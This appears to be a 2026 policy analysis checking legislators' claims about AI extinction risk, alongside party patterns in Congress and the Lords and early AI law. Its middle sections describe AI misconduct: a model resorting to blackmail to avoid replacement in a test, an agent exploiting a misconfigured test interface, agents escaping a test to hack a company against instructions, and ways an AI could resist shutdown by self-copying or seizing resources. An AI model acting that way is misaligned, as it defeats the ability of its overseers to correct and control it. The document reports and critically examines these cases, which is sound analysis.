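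Nobody seems to have published a newer survey of this kind. AI Impacts ran one in 2024, but its results had not appeared by October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models, and in November 2026 it still used the 2023 figures for comparison. A legislator may soon tell a chamber that AI models put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent. That figure would add little to the human estimates, because the models learned from text that includes them.

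*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from May and June 2026, is the latest survey of experts on AI catastrophe. It asked about an event in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The table compares this survey with the researcher surveys and with a 2022 study, summarised by Grace and colleagues, whose participants included superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

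| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, in three wordings | 5% or 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
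| Experts, 2026, if AI progresses slowly to 2030 | AI kills more than a tenth of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progresses rapidly to 2030 | AI kills more than a tenth of people by 2100 | 10% |

The last figure includes catastrophes that most people could survive, so it is not a 10 per cent chance of extinction. It is also conditional on AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The slow scenario describes AI as only a capable assistant, which already understates its abilities in mathematics and hacking.

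Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about smaller disasters. In 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the public gave 35 per cent. Legislators who want a number that experts broadly accept would do better to cite the expert forecast for these events, though it supports rules on infrastructure and cyber security more directly than a ban on superintelligence.

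Strasburger's argument still holds after the correction. He said that even a 1 per cent risk would be unthinkable in other industries, and every median in the table except the superforecasters' is above 1 per cent. His other figure, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, is harder to defend because it leaves out the lower estimates and he attributed it to unnamed reviews of expert opinion.

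### What Anthropic's chief executive said

Three weeks before Strasburger's speech, Lord Fairfax of Cameron said that the chief executive of Anthropic had put the chance of "AI destroying humanity" at between 10 and 25 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving that range for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That description is broader, because it would also cover a war or pandemic that killed a billion people but that humanity survived.

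NewsBusters made this change before Fairfax did. Amodei gave the estimate in a podcast interview on 6 October 2023. Within three weeks, NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) had quoted it accurately, but its headline referred to a "One-in-Four Chance of Destroying Humans", which changed catastrophe to extinction and kept only the top of the range.

Amodei's later remarks give Fairfax some excuse. In September 2025 an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei said he hated the term but gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains "p(doom)" as the chance that AI destroys humanity. A listener could reasonably take his answer as an estimate of extinction, though he still hadn't said it was one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes his figure in a list of estimates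 ranging from less than 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent, and warns that people define "doom" in different ways.

Sources give different figures for Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the existential risk from AI. According to Hansard, the MP Iqbal Mohamed quoted him in December 2025 as putting it at "more than 50%". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 10 to 20 per cent. A speaker who cites either figure should mention the other.

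Fairfax's main argument was that companies are racing to build something they consider extremely dangerous, so governments must stop them. Amodei's actual words support this argument just as well. But Fairfax also asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, which those words don't support.

Better quotations for this purpose appeared later in the year. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's estimate had no time limit, so the two figures cannot be averaged.

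Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted Amodei more carefully. He told the Lords that, in Amodei's view, humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. The words match the extract from Amodei's essay in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Hunt attached no probability to them.

### The model that tried blackmail

Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park said that in an experiment an Anthropic system had "attempted to blackmail its managing engineer" when told it would be shut down. He called this a glimpse of what losing control looks like.

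Anthropic described the experiment in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report that it published with the model in May 2025. The researchers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails that implied that a newer system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The scenario left it little choice except to accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair. In one version, where the replacement shared its values and was more capable, it chose blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. When it had more options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as pleading with managers by email. (A later study replaced the engineer with an executive.)

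Goldsmith correctly called it an experiment, but he didn't say that the company and the engineer were invented. No one lost control of the model, since the researchers had written everything it could see. They found that it tended to resist being replaced, which is one element of losing control.

The story became less accurate as other speakers repeated it. Three weeks later the Bishop of Hereford said that "early experimental examples of super AI" had threatened to blackmail their programmers. Claude Opus 4 was an ordinary commercial model, not a superintelligence. Twenty-one minutes after the bishop began, Lord Markham referred to examples "where AI has taken to blackmail" without mentioning the experiment.

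The bishop's mistake weakened his argument. The behaviour appeared in a test of a model that anyone could already use, so his demand for reliable ways to shut systems down was more urgent than he suggested. If only a superintelligence behaved like this, people could avoid the problem for now by not building one. The test result alone doesn't justify his moratorium, because developers might learn to remove the behaviour.

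Mohamed made a similar mistake in December. He said "we are already seeing" systems deceive users and show the beginnings of self-preservation. His evidence included tests of a Chinese model and CICERO, an AI that Meta trained to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Players routinely make and break promises in that game, so an AI that lies to win it is weak evidence about whether AI systems deceive their users.

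### The program that escaped on to the internet

Baroness Neville-Jones told the Lords in January 2026 of a case where "an AI programme has escaped autonomously on to the internet". She named no system, company or date, so nobody could check the claim.

Mohamed had told a more detailed story the month before, about an OpenAI system that got around "its own testing containment through a back door it created". This sounds like a hacking exercise in OpenAI's September 2024 system card for its o1 model. The program that the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model looked around the network, found an interface that the testers had misconfigured, and used it to start a new copy of the program and print the answer. The model did not create this back door, which the testers had left open by accident. The system card reports no escape on to the internet.

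Six months after Neville-Jones spoke, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. A similar claim would be true today, but that doesn't show she had good evidence in January. Her conclusion, that companies should have to report what they do with AI and submit to audit, doesn't depend on an escape having happened, just as companies have to keep financial accounts whether or not anyone has caught them stealing.

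### Where wrong goals come from

Strasburger defined misaligned systems as those "whose goals have been changed" so that they no longer fit human interests. This suggests that the system began with the right goals and that something, perhaps a hacker, altered them. Most researchers don't mean this by "misaligned", although it can happen, because further training can change a model's behaviour.

A system can have the wrong goals from the start. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes two ways this happens. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Or an agent may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere, as when an agent went to a coin's old location after the coin had been moved.

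The correction makes Strasburger's warning stronger. Good security would be enough to prevent the problem if a system became dangerous only when outsiders changed its goals, but if training itself can go wrong, developers also need ways to find out what a system has learned.

### The lowest level of the scale

Lord Tarassenko said in the same debate that general AI was "still only at level 1" of five on a Google DeepMind scale. Level 1 corresponds to the ability of an unskilled person.

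DeepMind's researchers published the scale in November 2023 and placed ChatGPT and other chatbots of that time on level 1. Tarassenko presented the rating as current more than two years later, although models had improved greatly. By December 2026, level 1 was clearly too low. The month before, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, and the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An unskilled person could not have contributed much to that proof. It is less clear whether AI has reached level 2, which requires the ability of a typical skilled adult over a wide range of tasks, because today's models are excellent at some kinds of work and unreliable at others.

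The old rating made AI sound safer than it was, but Tarassenko still wanted ministers to start consulting on regulation before models reached level 2, which he expected of the next generation. Models had already advanced past the old rating, so the consultation was more urgent than he thought.

### Can language models get there?

According to Hansard, Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle said on 8 January that a growing number of experts think AI would need something like a body to reach human-level intelligence. Without one, she said, "the large language model-type approach will never get us to that point".

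Some experts believe this, including Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. But "never" is much stronger than the typical forecast. Researchers in the 2023 survey collectively gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, although the survey had no question about whether language models would achieve this.

Experts have also underestimated what these models can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving one by 2040. Claude's proof came 14 years before that deadline, and Claude had no body, though a 30 per cent forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. Bennett could still be right about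 some abilities, such as handling unfamiliar objects. She could also argue that Claude, after much further training, is no longer just a language model, but then her claim has little bearing on the systems companies are building.

None of this affects Bennett's main argument. She worried that people would rely on AI for services such as flood warnings, which fail when the power or the data supply fails. That risk exists whether or not AI ever matches human abilities.

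### "Just unplug it"

In January 2026, Fairfax raised and rejected the idea that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. "They simply would not allow us to pull the plug out," he said, and then recommended the film *Ex Machina*. No peer argued for the idea that month.

The idea has serious supporters outside Parliament. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, from 2016. He asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?", and whether they would not then turn the computers off. They set out a more general version of the argument:

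1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to make several choices, such as building it, letting it control its own resources and giving it access to weapons.
2. At each of these points, and even afterwards by shutting it down, people could intervene.
3. People can therefore prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that people's early choices matter but doubt that people could rely on later ones. A superintelligence could copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to stop it. It could use hacking to get resources that nobody had granted it, or make itself so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause a disaster. They also doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time to stop building it, because new models have surprised their developers.

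Their reply shows what a superintelligence might be able to do, partly because they define it as far better than people at planning and persuasion. It doesn't show that such a system would want to resist, or that developers will ever build one. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers.)

Schmidt's two questions have different answers for the systems of December 2026. People can still turn the computers off, and nobody has reported an AI that its makers were unable to stop. But people don't always notice when something has gone wrong. Anthropic overlooked its own models' escapes for months. The unplugging argument is therefore right that people can turn an AI off, but too optimistic that they will notice when they need to. Fairfax's opposite claim, that AI "would not allow us", is a prediction about superintelligence, and the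 only support he offered for it was a film.

### Is it science fiction?

Speakers often deny that the danger is science fiction, but nobody in the January debates said it was. Mohamed gave the usual denial in December, saying that loss of control was "the stated concern of the scientists who build this technology". That proves that scientists are worried, but not that loss of control will happen.

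AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a company in 2026, so it is wrong to call the whole subject science fiction. Nobody has seen an AI take lasting power over people, and extinction remains a forecast. But calling these outcomes science fiction gives no reason to reject them, since submarines also appeared in novels before they worked. A sceptic would do better to name the step in the argument that won't happen.

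### Errors that recur

Old figures mislead in both directions. The 2022 survey made researchers sound more worried than they were in 2023, and DeepMind's scale made AI sound weaker than it was. Figures about what AI can do may be wrong within months, sooner than figures about opinion, which may last a few years.

Speakers often describe tests of AI models as if they were real events, usually without lying. A speaker with four minutes leaves out the test's set-up, and the next speaker doesn't know there was one. The omitted details are those a sceptic would ask about, such as whether the model had any other option.

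Another common error is to misstate the size of the disaster. Fairfax described a civilisation-wide catastrophe as extinction. In May 2023 Senator Blumenthal made the opposite error by suggesting that a remark about the end of humanity might really be about jobs. Asking how many people would die makes both mistakes easy to catch.

Films offer vivid examples but no evidence about AI, because a screenwriter decides what the machine does. This applies to *Ex Machina*, which came up in the Lords, and to the clip from *The Matrix* that a House committee watched in 2025. For the same reason, a danger's appearance in a film is not grounds for dismissing it.

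The most damaging error is to treat different threats as one. Strasburger listed five: a small group using superintelligence to seize power, lasting totalitarian surveillance, war, engineered diseases and a takeover by AI. He then asked how likely "one or more of these doomsday scenarios" was, and answered with figures for extinction or existential catastrophe. The researchers behind those figures had not estimated the chance of totalitarian surveillance or of war. The total risk from the threats he listed could be much higher than his figures, but no single safeguard would deal with all of them. A moratorium on superintelligence might prevent a takeover while leaving governments free to spy on people with the AI they already have.

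### Does a capable AI seek power?

Many of these warnings assume that very capable systems will try to gain power and avoid shutdown. Strasburger described this as one possible route to disaster, while Fairfax treated it as certain. The usual support for it is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that this supports much less than people think. He separates three claims:

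1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first is hard to deny, but an AI takeover would require something like the third. Thorstad compares power with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful and still refuse to harm anyone to get it.

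He accepts that training can produce wrong goals. But a system that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned, and nobody would fear it. The examples of failure, such as the agent with the bucket, mostly involve very simple systems. Language models understand much more about what people want than these systems do. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

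Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put the argument on a mathematical basis. They defined the power an agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in that state, and V\*(*s*) is the total reward from the best plan starting there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the future, and E averages over the different rewards the agent might have. Power is therefore the agent's average ability to do well later across those rewards.

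They proved that, in a certain sense, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on, which lets it choose any of nine others and remain there. If the ten states have different rewards, then in nine-tenths of the possible ways to assign those rewards, the best state is one that the agent can reach only by staying on. In those cases, an agent that cares enough about the future will stay on.

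Thorstad objects that an agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower anybody, and that the counting leads to absurd results. Suppose 90 harmless states are added to an original 10, and in each of them the agent can only count sheep forever. Thorstad calls this place Dreamland. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose to go there. Either that would really work, in which case the danger is easy to remove, or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

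His last objection is the most important. The theorem counts possible sets of rewards, but training doesn't select one at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

These objections show that the leading arguments don't prove a takeover likely, but not that it is unlikely, and there are good replies to them. Thorstad's third claim is about a wide range of agents, but the argument he criticises is only that some misaligned systems will seek power, and one capable enough system could be enough for a takeover. Knowing what is right also doesn't guarantee doing it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors' instructions, but carried on. Thorstad could reply that they wanted the answers to an assignment, which is very different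 from wanting to rule the world.

Researchers' opinions are also mixed. The 2023 survey asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 worrying or reassuring traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median researcher thought less likely than not. Yet 54 per cent said the problem raised in Stuart Russell's version of the argument about wrong goals was very important or among the most important in the field. These answers are consistent, because an improbable danger can still deserve a great deal of work. Legislators have good grounds for saying that a superintelligence might seek power and resist shutdown, but nobody has shown that it would.

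## How party and office shape what legislators say

Democrats in Congress warn about human extinction more often than Republicans do, although members of both parties say that very capable AI is coming. At Westminster, it is hard to tell from a peer's party whether they want a moratorium on superintelligence. Whether the speaker is a minister matters more, since both main parties have complained about delay when in opposition and put off legislation when in government.

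### A study of every member of Congress

A broad but rough comparison of members' views comes from an informal study that one person carried out with AI models for a few hundred dollars. It had three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with web search, gathered each member's public statements on AI.
2. GPT-4o scored each member on how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about existential risk, and how far competition with China drives their views.
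3. The author plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, and looked for patterns.

Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, so the plots omit them. Few of the other members took AGI seriously, and those who did were not concentrated in either party. The scores for existential risk looked mostly like noise, but most of the most worried members were Democrats. Both parties talked a great deal about China. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk about AI only in terms of China.

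The author judged these patterns by eye and gave no correlations or margins of error, so a reader can't tell a small real difference from chance. The author checked the quotations in the article but only some of GPT-4o's scores, and admitted the scores were noisy. The 151 missing members may also think differently from those who speak about AI.

Some of the gap between the parties may also be a difference in vocabulary, because of how the scoring instructions were worded. To score highest for existential risk, a member had to see AI as a risk to humanity, "not just the US". A Republican who fears an AI-designed pandemic and calls it a threat to national security would therefore score lower than a Democrat who fears the same pandemic and calls it a threat to humanity.

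### The 21 names

The author also named 21 members who seemed to take AGI seriously and gave a short verdict on each. Ten are Democrats, ten are Republicans, and one is Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Party seems not to matter by that count, but it does seem to matter when the same members are sorted by the author's verdicts on safety.

| Verdict on concern with safety | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
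|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 9: Sanders, Blumenthal, Foster, Sherman, Wasserman Schultz, Lieu, Beyer, Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda | 2: Hawley, Moran |
| "Somewhat" or "maybe" | 1: Murphy | 2: Rounds, Crenshaw |
| Not concerned, or not clearly so | 1: Slotkin | 6: Crawford, Guthrie, Westerman, Mace, Burlison, Ricketts |
| Total | 11 | 10 |

The first row includes Don Beyer, whom the author called "mostly" concerned, and Jill Tokuda, whose classification is based on very few statements. Nine of 11 legislators on the Democratic side are concerned, compared with two of ten Republicans. Counting all the doubtful cases as concerned narrows the gap to ten of 11 against four of ten.

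Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap: if the 11 "concerned" verdicts were shuffled at random among the 21 names, Democrats would get nine or more of them less than once in a hundred shuffles. But that calculation takes the list of names as given, and the author picked 4 per cent of Congress without stating a cut-off score. If Democrats attract notice when they talk about extinction and Republicans when they talk about China, the list would consist mostly of worried Democrats and hawkish Republicans, whatever their colleagues thought.

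Some of the quotations barely justify including the speaker on the list. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is quoted as saying that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could believe without expecting AGI. Removing a few such names would also end the even split between the parties.

The verdicts can also hide agreement. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said humankind might have been better off not discovering AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and the race was on. The author classified him as mostly focused on the race. Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that even a one in 1,000 chance of the end of humanity was too much to ignore. The two men may disagree less about the danger than about whether anyone can still do something about it.

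### How the pattern held up in autumn 2026

The study seems to predate the summer's incidents, so members' later behaviour is a partial test of its findings. Six of the main bills on frontier AI that autumn were the superintelligence ban, the MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts, the kill-switch bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill. Their 11 lead sponsors were seven Democrats, three Republicans and Sanders. Six of these sponsors are in the table's "concerned" row, including both Republicans in that row, and none are in the other rows. However, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in 2025, so it may have contributed to the study's rating of them as concerned.

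Only legislators on the left sponsored the ban. Greg Casar, who proposed it with Sanders, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, backed the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider stronger than either of its two Democratic rivals.

Republicans who backed restrictions tended to give different reasons than Democrats did. In the announcement from Rep. Jacobs's office, Maloy praised the SAFE AI Act for bringing in "an outside set of eyes", while Beyer cited the recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".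 This let him argue for a law without accusing President Trump of neglect. Nathaniel Moran of Texas told Republicans that safeguards that still let America move fast would help them win in 2028.

Democrats don't all put safety first either. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise and sweeping regulation. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts favored compromise. She offered a draft with the Republican Jay Obernolte and, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), presented it as avoiding policies that could hinder innovation. By December her tone was more urgent. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argued that voters had backed guardrails in the midterm elections and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

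George Whitesides, a California Democrat, said that having to choose between doing nothing and banning AI was "a false choice" when he, Beyer and Moran founded a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

The study's account of Elissa Slotkin of Michigan soon went out of date. It described her as mostly concerned about losing to China and quoted her as saying that AI raised some of the same questions as nuclear weapons. By December, Newsweek reports, she was calling for a pause and for a joint congressional committee like the one that oversaw atomic energy after 1946. She still compared AI with nuclear technology, but now used the comparison to argue for limits.

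### Why the parties might differ

Differences in voters' fears are unlikely to explain why the two parties' legislators talk differently about AI catastrophe. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, cite a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Seventeen per cent of Trump's voters thought this almost certain, as did the same share of Kamala Harris's. This is one answer in one poll, but it suggests that the most frightened voters are equally common in both parties.

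Ideology explains which remedies members choose better than it explains who worries. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax" but still wanted regulation to start with the industry, which fits a general suspicion of government. The worried members include conservatives such as Hawley, as well as Lord Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith, who want superintelligence banned. Conservatives may also object to federal power more than to rules. According to Transformer, Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Rand Paul asked the Senate's leader in June 2025 to drop a plan to block state AI laws for a decade.

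Dislike of technology companies can unite people who agree on little else. In September 2026 Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both spoke at an event in Washington called the Pro-Human AI Assembly. In 2023 Hawley feared that a few corporations would become governments unto themselves. But the same dislike can lead someone to reject warnings about AI, because many of them come from the companies. David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if their models frightened them. He said that if they wouldn't, their call for rules was "another bid for regulatory capture". Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, accused Democrats of following the laboratories' leaders "in lockstep".

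There is very little evidence on whether religion shapes legislators' views on AI. Hawley has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, worries about AI's spiritual effects, and a bishop supported a moratorium in the Lords. Hawley and Murphy are from different parties, and both object to what AI might do to human nature, which someone could worry about without expecting anyone to die. Without a comparison of members' faith with their views on AI, religion's influence is only a guess.

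Three of the members the study rated strongest on safety, all Democrats, have some technical background. Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu of California studied computer science, and Beyer enrolled in a master's course in machine learning in his seventies. Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, isn't among the 21 names, although he later led a bill that addresses catastrophic risk. Technical training may draw members to the subject without determining what they conclude about it.

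Loyalty to the administration best explains how Republicans behaved in September 2026. On 10 September, Rozen reported that a few Republicans had joined the calls for new rules. On 14 September, Trump called an AI takeover a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On 15 September, the Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could "self-police". Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their policy lunch that day did not discuss AI regulation in depth.

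Some of the Republicans who departed from Trump's line had less to fear from him, or more to gain from voters outside his base. Tillis was retiring. Susan Collins of Maine and Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate, were both in close races. Collins spoke of balancing AI's promise with its risks, and Rogers said "we must slow down development of AI". In 2023 and 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, Republican senators such as Lindsey Graham and Mitt Romney had been open to licences or federal safeguards.

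These are only a few cases, and a Republican who agrees with Trump isn't necessarily obeying him. Johnson gave his own reason, that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Hawley kept pressing for his bill after Trump's post. Solender quotes a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do to computer networks.

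Donations are harder to link to the gap between the parties. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, said Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it". But the donors include both OpenAI and Anthropic, which have wanted different rules. Other money has gone to a campaign to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, which Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

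*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a backlash in both parties had led the AI super PACs to change tactics by late October. Donors may favour members who already agree with them, so a match between a member's funding and opinions would not show which came first.

### Party and the moratorium at Westminster

The Lords debates of 8 and 29 January 2026 give a clearer count, because the first included calls for a ban and the second was about a moratorium. Hansard records 13 speakers on 8 January, six of them Conservatives, and 11 on 29 January, when Labour was the largest group with three. Two peers spoke in both debates, so the table covers 22 people. In the table, "support" includes support for a ban.

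| Group | Speakers | Support | Want one, but think it impossible for now | Oppose, or think it would fail | No stated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Labour backbenchers | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Labour ministers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Liberal Democrat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossbench | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Green | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-affiliated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
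| Bishop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Both large parties had members on each side. The two Liberal Democrats agreed with each other, but two people are too few to establish a party line. The crossbenchers, who have no party, were the most doubtful group. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, is hard to place. She agreed with "almost everything" Fairfax said, which included a call for a ban, but she asked only for legislation.

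This sample is also self-selected, so it can't show what most Conservative or Labour peers think. But it shows that a Conservative can call for a ban on superintelligence without obviously breaking with the party, whereas no Republican had sponsored Sanders's ban.

ControlAI's campaign also crosses party lines. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it had more than 125 supporters in Parliament by July 2026. Baroness Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign there, wanted ministers to recognise superintelligence as a security threat and to invest seriously in British AI. Labour ministers already shared the aim of investing, so the disagreement within the party was about recognising the threat.

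### In office and in opposition

Neither minister took a position on a moratorium in January, but eight of the other 20 speakers didn't either, so holding office can't be the only reason for not taking one. A better test of the effect of office is to compare what the same party says in government and in opposition.

In July 2023, when the Conservatives were in government, Viscount Camrose promised peers monitoring but no bill. In January 2026, now in opposition, he said AI was moving "far faster than anyone has expected". On the same day his Conservative colleague Lord Colgrain complained that Labour had "stalled" on binding regulation, though the Conservative government whose record he praised had not passed any such law either.

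Labour moved the other way. In opposition it had called for precaution and promised binding rules for a few companies. In January 2026 its minister Lord Leong said he personally thought it would be "very difficult" to have one AI bill "to cover everything", though the rules Labour had promised were much narrower than that.

Labour's change is better evidence than Camrose's that holding office affects what legislators say. Camrose had left government by 2026, but AI had also become much more capable, so either could explain why he sounded more alarmed. Labour became more hesitant about legislation while the evidence of danger was growing, so taking office is a more likely explanation for its change than new evidence.

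Ministers have reasons for caution that backbenchers lack. They speak for the whole government, including departments that want growth, and have to deal with the companies they might regulate. Leong told peers that American firms provide most of the best models, and that Britain had signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere partly to secure access to them. A minister who threatens to ban a company's main project might lose that access. Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, could ask for a moratorium without running that risk.

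Evidence can still change what ministers say, since Kanishka Narayan and Andy Burnham both sounded more worried by the end of 2026 while still in office. But they changed how they described the danger more than what they promised to do.

Congress has a similar divide between leaders and other members. Among Republicans, Johnson opposed regulation while Moran and Maloy sponsored it. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, did not think any AI proposal was ready for a vote. John Thune, the majority leader, was unsure whether his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would gain "any traction". Unlike the members who announce bills, leaders have to find time and votes for them.

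Democrats also sought stricter AI rules after losing the Senate. When they controlled it in 2024, Chuck Schumer's working group left rules for dangerous models to the committees. In 2026, they wrote bills that would let the government block a model's release. As in Camrose's case, AI had become more capable in the meantime, so losing power may not be the reason for the change.

The comparison will be easier once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. In September, Lieu, one of the party's House leaders, had already suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI, according to Solender. Worried members could question companies there, but creating the committee would not commit the party's leaders to a vote on any of the bills.

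## What became law, and whether the debates caused it

In December 2026 California had a law in force on catastrophic risk from AI, and New York had one that would take effect on 1 January. Congress and the British Parliament had passed no such law, although their members had discussed the subject at length. In June the Trump administration had used an existing export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, without a new vote in Congress.

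### A test for influence

It is reasonable to credit a debate with a law if four things are true:

1. The debate came first.
2. The law uses the debate's definitions or remedies.
3. People who took part in making the law credit the debate.
4. No rival cause, such as an incident, a company's lobbying or an executive decision, explains the result as well.

Two bills can have matching definitions because both copied from a third text. California's SB 1047 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in Congress both covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But President Biden had used that number in an executive order in October 2023, before either bill existed, so the shared threshold doesn't show that the senators were following California. Claims of credit also need checking, because campaigners and legislators both like to think they had influence.

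Rival causes are the hardest to judge, because an incident's effect often depends on an earlier debate. If legislators have already argued over a bill when something goes wrong, they can pass it quickly, and both the incident and the debate are partly responsible for the law.

### California's first attempt

In 2018, before chatbots were popular, California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles. These principles, which came from a conference of researchers, include a warning that AI's risks may be catastrophic or existential. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to address such risks.

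Witnesses at the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June 2024 had two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's written analysis for members, *SB 1047* (2024), explains the committee's reasoning much more fully. The version of the bill that the committee considered covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, as well as substantially retrained versions of those models.

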